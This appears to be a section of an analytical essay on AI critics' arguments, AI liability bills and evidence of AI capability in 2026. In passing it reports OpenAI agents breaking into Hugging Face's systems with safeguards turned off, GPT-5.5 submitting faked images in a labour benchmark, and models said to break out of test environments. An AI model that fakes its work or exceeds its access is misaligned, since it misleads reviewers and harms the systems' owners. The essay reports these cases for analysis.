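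Because a company can't pay more than it has, the limits of liability matter more to people who fear catastrophe than to people who were turned down for a job. Suppose that a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million, so the threat of lawsuits gives it reason to spend only about a tenth as much on safety as the full harm would justify. Compulsory insurance or rules that apply before release could make up some of the difference. Someone who fears extinction therefore has good reason to want such rules added to liability, but no obvious reason to want them to replace it.

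Politicians have also combined the two concerns. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes Hawley as saying that parents and other consumers could then sue over harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text covers both developers and businesses that deploy AI, and has a part on unfair contract terms that limit liability. The same week, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed testing advanced models for dangers including loss of control. In a single post in October 2026, Sanders (2026) demanded that the government pause advanced AI and prosecute AI executives whose products break the law. Such prosecutions would be difficult because most serious crimes require proof of what a person knew or intended.

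A newer proposal, Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties who have no contract with an AI developer to sue when its agents injure them, Wu reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). A company in Hugging Face's position might then find it easier to sue OpenAI, whether or not reporters called the agents rogue. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, would impose civil penalties on developers that broke federal safety rules, though such penalties normally go to the government rather than the victim. One of its sponsors cited models that "break out of test environments" as a reason for the bill, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsor was arguing for penalties on companies by citing the kind of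 event that Domino and Weedon feared would hide a company's responsibility.

Congress has enacted none of these bills. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor. In most states, someone injured by an AI agent in December 2026 would still have to rely mainly on laws that predate ChatGPT.

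## Whether the critique depends on AI being weaker than its makers say

Many critics claim that AI systems are flawed and that the companies' accounts of them are hype. Only some of the critics' conclusions depend on this claim. For example, a court can hold an AI company liable without deciding how capable its product is. The distinction matters more now because AI has become far more capable since critics first made the claim.

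### How critics state the premise

In its 2025 chapter on AGI, the AI Now Institute wrote of "the shallowness of today's AI models". It relied on a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of these, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 84 per cent said that the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for it. The institute also cited Emily Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell for a deeper objection, that AI cannot create anything and can only reflect, compress and remix what people have made. Bender had also denied, in her 2021 paper, that language models understand language.

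The majority answers in the survey don't show that current models are shallow, because the questions were about AGI. A researcher who expected AI to take over half of all office work by 2030, without matching people at everything, could have given both of those answers. So could one who expected AGI to come from a method nobody had yet invented. The majority may still be right about AGI.

Timnit Gebru objects to the evidence itself. In *Timnit Gebru*, Satyanarayana (2026) quotes her describing AI research as "corporate-driven and sloppy". She considers it misleading because researchers neglect basic practices such as keeping test questions out of a model's training data. This is a serious objection to benchmark scores, since a model can do well on questions it has already seen. In November, Gebru was still denying that "magical machine gods" exist. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger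 of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that when journalists ask how she knows, she replies that she isn't the person they should be asking. She is right that people who predict a god should have to prove it. But the dispute over AI's strength is mostly about smaller claims, and there is now good evidence for several of them.

### What the systems had done by December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their result was stronger than one OpenAI had released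 in September.

Alpöge wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It runs to 17 million lines, so nobody will read it through. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

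Gebru's objection to benchmarks doesn't apply here, because no proof existed for a model to memorise and people outside Anthropic checked the result. The result also counts against the view that AI can't create. The proof may recombine known techniques, but so do most human proofs. Whether Claude understands prime numbers remains open, but the checkers didn't need to settle that to verify the proof. Similarly, whether an AI understands what it is doing is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, since a program that breaks into a hospital's network does the same damage either way.

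Long software tasks have also become feasible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes models that helped the company's engineers finish software migrations (moving a program to a new language or platform) that would otherwise have been infeasible. The models also took 30 hours to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check.

The best measure of how well AI does ordinary paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, the researchers collected 240 real projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable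 client would accept it.

| Date | Best agent | Projects a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models explain only part of the rise. In July the testers added a second agent that inspected the work as a fussy client would and sent it back for correction. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, three times the limit for the other models.

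### What still goes wrong

Even the November agent failed on nearly six projects in ten. Some failures are hard to spot. In one project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, and a reviewer could catch this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. 新智元 reports that when the testers used AI to review the work, it overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold.

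Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. In October, the two best models scored 65 per cent on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

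Hong and colleagues suggest three reasons why benchmarks make AI look better at jobs than it is. Many benchmarks compare new models with older ones rather than with people, use only tasks that are easy to grade, and cover material that developers have trained their models for. Mathematics is the easiest to grade because a computer can quickly check whether a proof is valid, whereas no computer can yet predict whether a client will like an animation. A model could therefore help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still draw a bad floor plan.

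The value of such a model depends heavily on checking. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 projects of median length, spends two hours checking each result, and pays professionals to redo the failures from scratch. At July's success rate, checking takes 200 hours and redoing takes 965, for a total of 1,165 hours, slightly more than the 1,150 the professionals would have needed without AI. At November's rate, the total falls to about 875 hours, almost a quarter less than without AI. Skipping the checks would save far more time, but at November's rate the company would deliver 59 failed projects.

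Children's chatbot toys show what can happen when a product is sold without adequate checks. In tests reported by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, the toys discussed sex, drugs and dangerous acts with child testers. Amazon has since begun removing most unapproved chatbot toys, according to the news digest *Jobs & economy* from AIAIAI.FYI.

### How critics have adjusted

In October 2025, Salvaggio's *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) called AI "hopelessly stupid" and argued that its apparent progress often came from design tricks that made its language more plausible. That part of the essay has aged badly, because plausible language can't make an invalid proof pass a proof checker. The essay's main argument, that believing in AGI is itself a danger, has lasted better. Salvaggio argued that people who think superhuman AI is six to ten years away are more willing to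 trust today's brittle systems with work those systems can't do. Salvaggio also defended the people who worry about AGI as well-meaning experts, which is more than many critics had conceded in 2023.

By September 2026 Jacobin had taken a more cautious line, in Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here*. Marcetic blamed present harm on "flawed, error-ridden" technology rather than on technology smarter than people, but he accepted that a future superintelligence was worth worrying about. His main example, from CNN, was a US military analyst who used a chatbot that spring to report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had taken off before officials found the mistake.

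The examples have changed along with the argument. Bender and Gebru's 2021 paper dealt with biased training data and carbon emissions. Marcetic wrote about a near-clash between nuclear powers and about software that helps the US military choose bombing targets. Marcetic's examples are also present harms, but they are much closer in scale to what the signatories of the extinction statement feared.

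Critics can also adjust the argument by accepting that AI systems can do dangerous things but denying that they act on their own account. Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, compares talk of "rogue" agents to the 1920s advertisements that gave bad breath a medical name to sell Listerine. Like Heidy Khlaaf, Dinesh blames the break-in at Hugging Face on human decisions. OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards, and its agents first got in with login details that someone had left in a public dataset. OpenAI also translated the agents' terse notes into first-person sentences, which made them read like a fictional character's thoughts.

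This is good evidence about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the agents are weak. Dinesh accepts that they also discovered real vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems. An agent has no legal responsibility, but its owner still needs to know how much harm it can do.

Gebru gave a more useful rule in an older interview with the technology news site The Markup. She objected to calling language models intelligent because the word helps companies escape their duty to build safe systems, and added, "If there are certain capabilities that these models possess, let's describe them." A critic who followed that advice today would have to describe some formidable capabilities, but could still refuse to call the models minds.

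### If AI is weak

If progress stopped and current systems proved too unreliable for most of the work their makers have promised, the charge of hype would be right. The main dangers would then be unreliable tools being used for important jobs and an enormous waste of money. If much of the roughly $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 failed to pay off, shareholders would bear the first losses. Electricity customers might also have to pay for power lines to data centres that had closed.

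If AI is weaker than its makers say, concentrated ownership of it would matter less. Critics who say both that AI is overhyped and that it concentrates power seldom acknowledge this. Control of a product that doesn't work gives a company little lasting power. The largest companies would still have their cloud businesses, search engines and lobbyists, but they had those before ChatGPT. Any further power would come from other people's belief in AI. An employer who trusts a bad hiring tool gives its maker a say in who gets a job, and a government that expects AGI may hand over land and tax breaks. That power is real, but it would shrink as people found out the product was poor.

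Even if AI is weak, some risk of extinction remains. Jacobin points out that any fighting between the United States and China could turn nuclear. In that story, an officer only had to believe the chatbot, which didn't need a plan or any ability to resist people.

People trust AI more as it improves, so flawed AI can do more harm as it gets better. Suppose an office receives 1,000 AI-written intelligence reports. If half are wrong, nobody will act on one without checking it, but if only 2 per cent are wrong, busy analysts may stop checking and send 20 false reports up the chain of command. The harms that critics now cite do not require AI to be weak, because they come from systems that are good enough for people to trust but still make mistakes.

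### If AI is strong

Suppose instead that AI keeps improving until it can do most research, programming and office work. The AI Now Institute argues, in one clause of a chapter that mostly makes the opposite case, that AGI, if anyone ever achieved it, would further concentrate power in the companies that already control data and compute.

Of the inputs the institute lists, skilled staff are the only one that companies can't own, because staff can resign, as Jacob Coxon did, or talk to an outside evaluator. If AI could do their work, a company with enough chips could run AI in their place, and nobody inside would be in a position to object. The fear that a small group could use AI to seize power also depends on AI being able to replace staff in this way.

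| Claim in the critique | If AI is weak | If AI is strong |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies control the inputs | True, but worth less to them | True, and more dangerous |
| Companies exaggerate what AI can do | Holds | Fails, except about reliability |
| Extinction is a distraction | Mostly holds | Needs separate evidence that the danger is small |
| Companies must answer for what they build | Holds | Holds, with more at stake |
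| Executives shouldn't decide how much risk is acceptable | Holds | Holds more strongly |

The claim about distraction depends most on AI being weaker than its makers say, and Lennard's point about convenience doesn't change that. If AI could soon escape human control, a legislator who spent time on the problem would not be distracted, even if the subject suited Sam Altman.

AI's strength doesn't establish that people will lose control of it. The argument that they will begins with systems more capable than people, and the record of 2026 makes this step much more likely. That record is much weaker evidence on whether such systems will have aims their makers didn't intend or could stop anyone from switching them off, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence on either point.

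Some critics, such as Torres, argue as though AI were strong. Even Gebru's reading of the executives' message would be stronger on this assumption than on her own. She told Duran that their warnings carry a coded offer: utopia if the right people control the machine, and apocalypse if anyone else does. If the machine is real, accepting that offer would give a few executives control that might be impossible to take back later, whereas if it is a fiction, the offer is only a sales pitch that customers will eventually see through.
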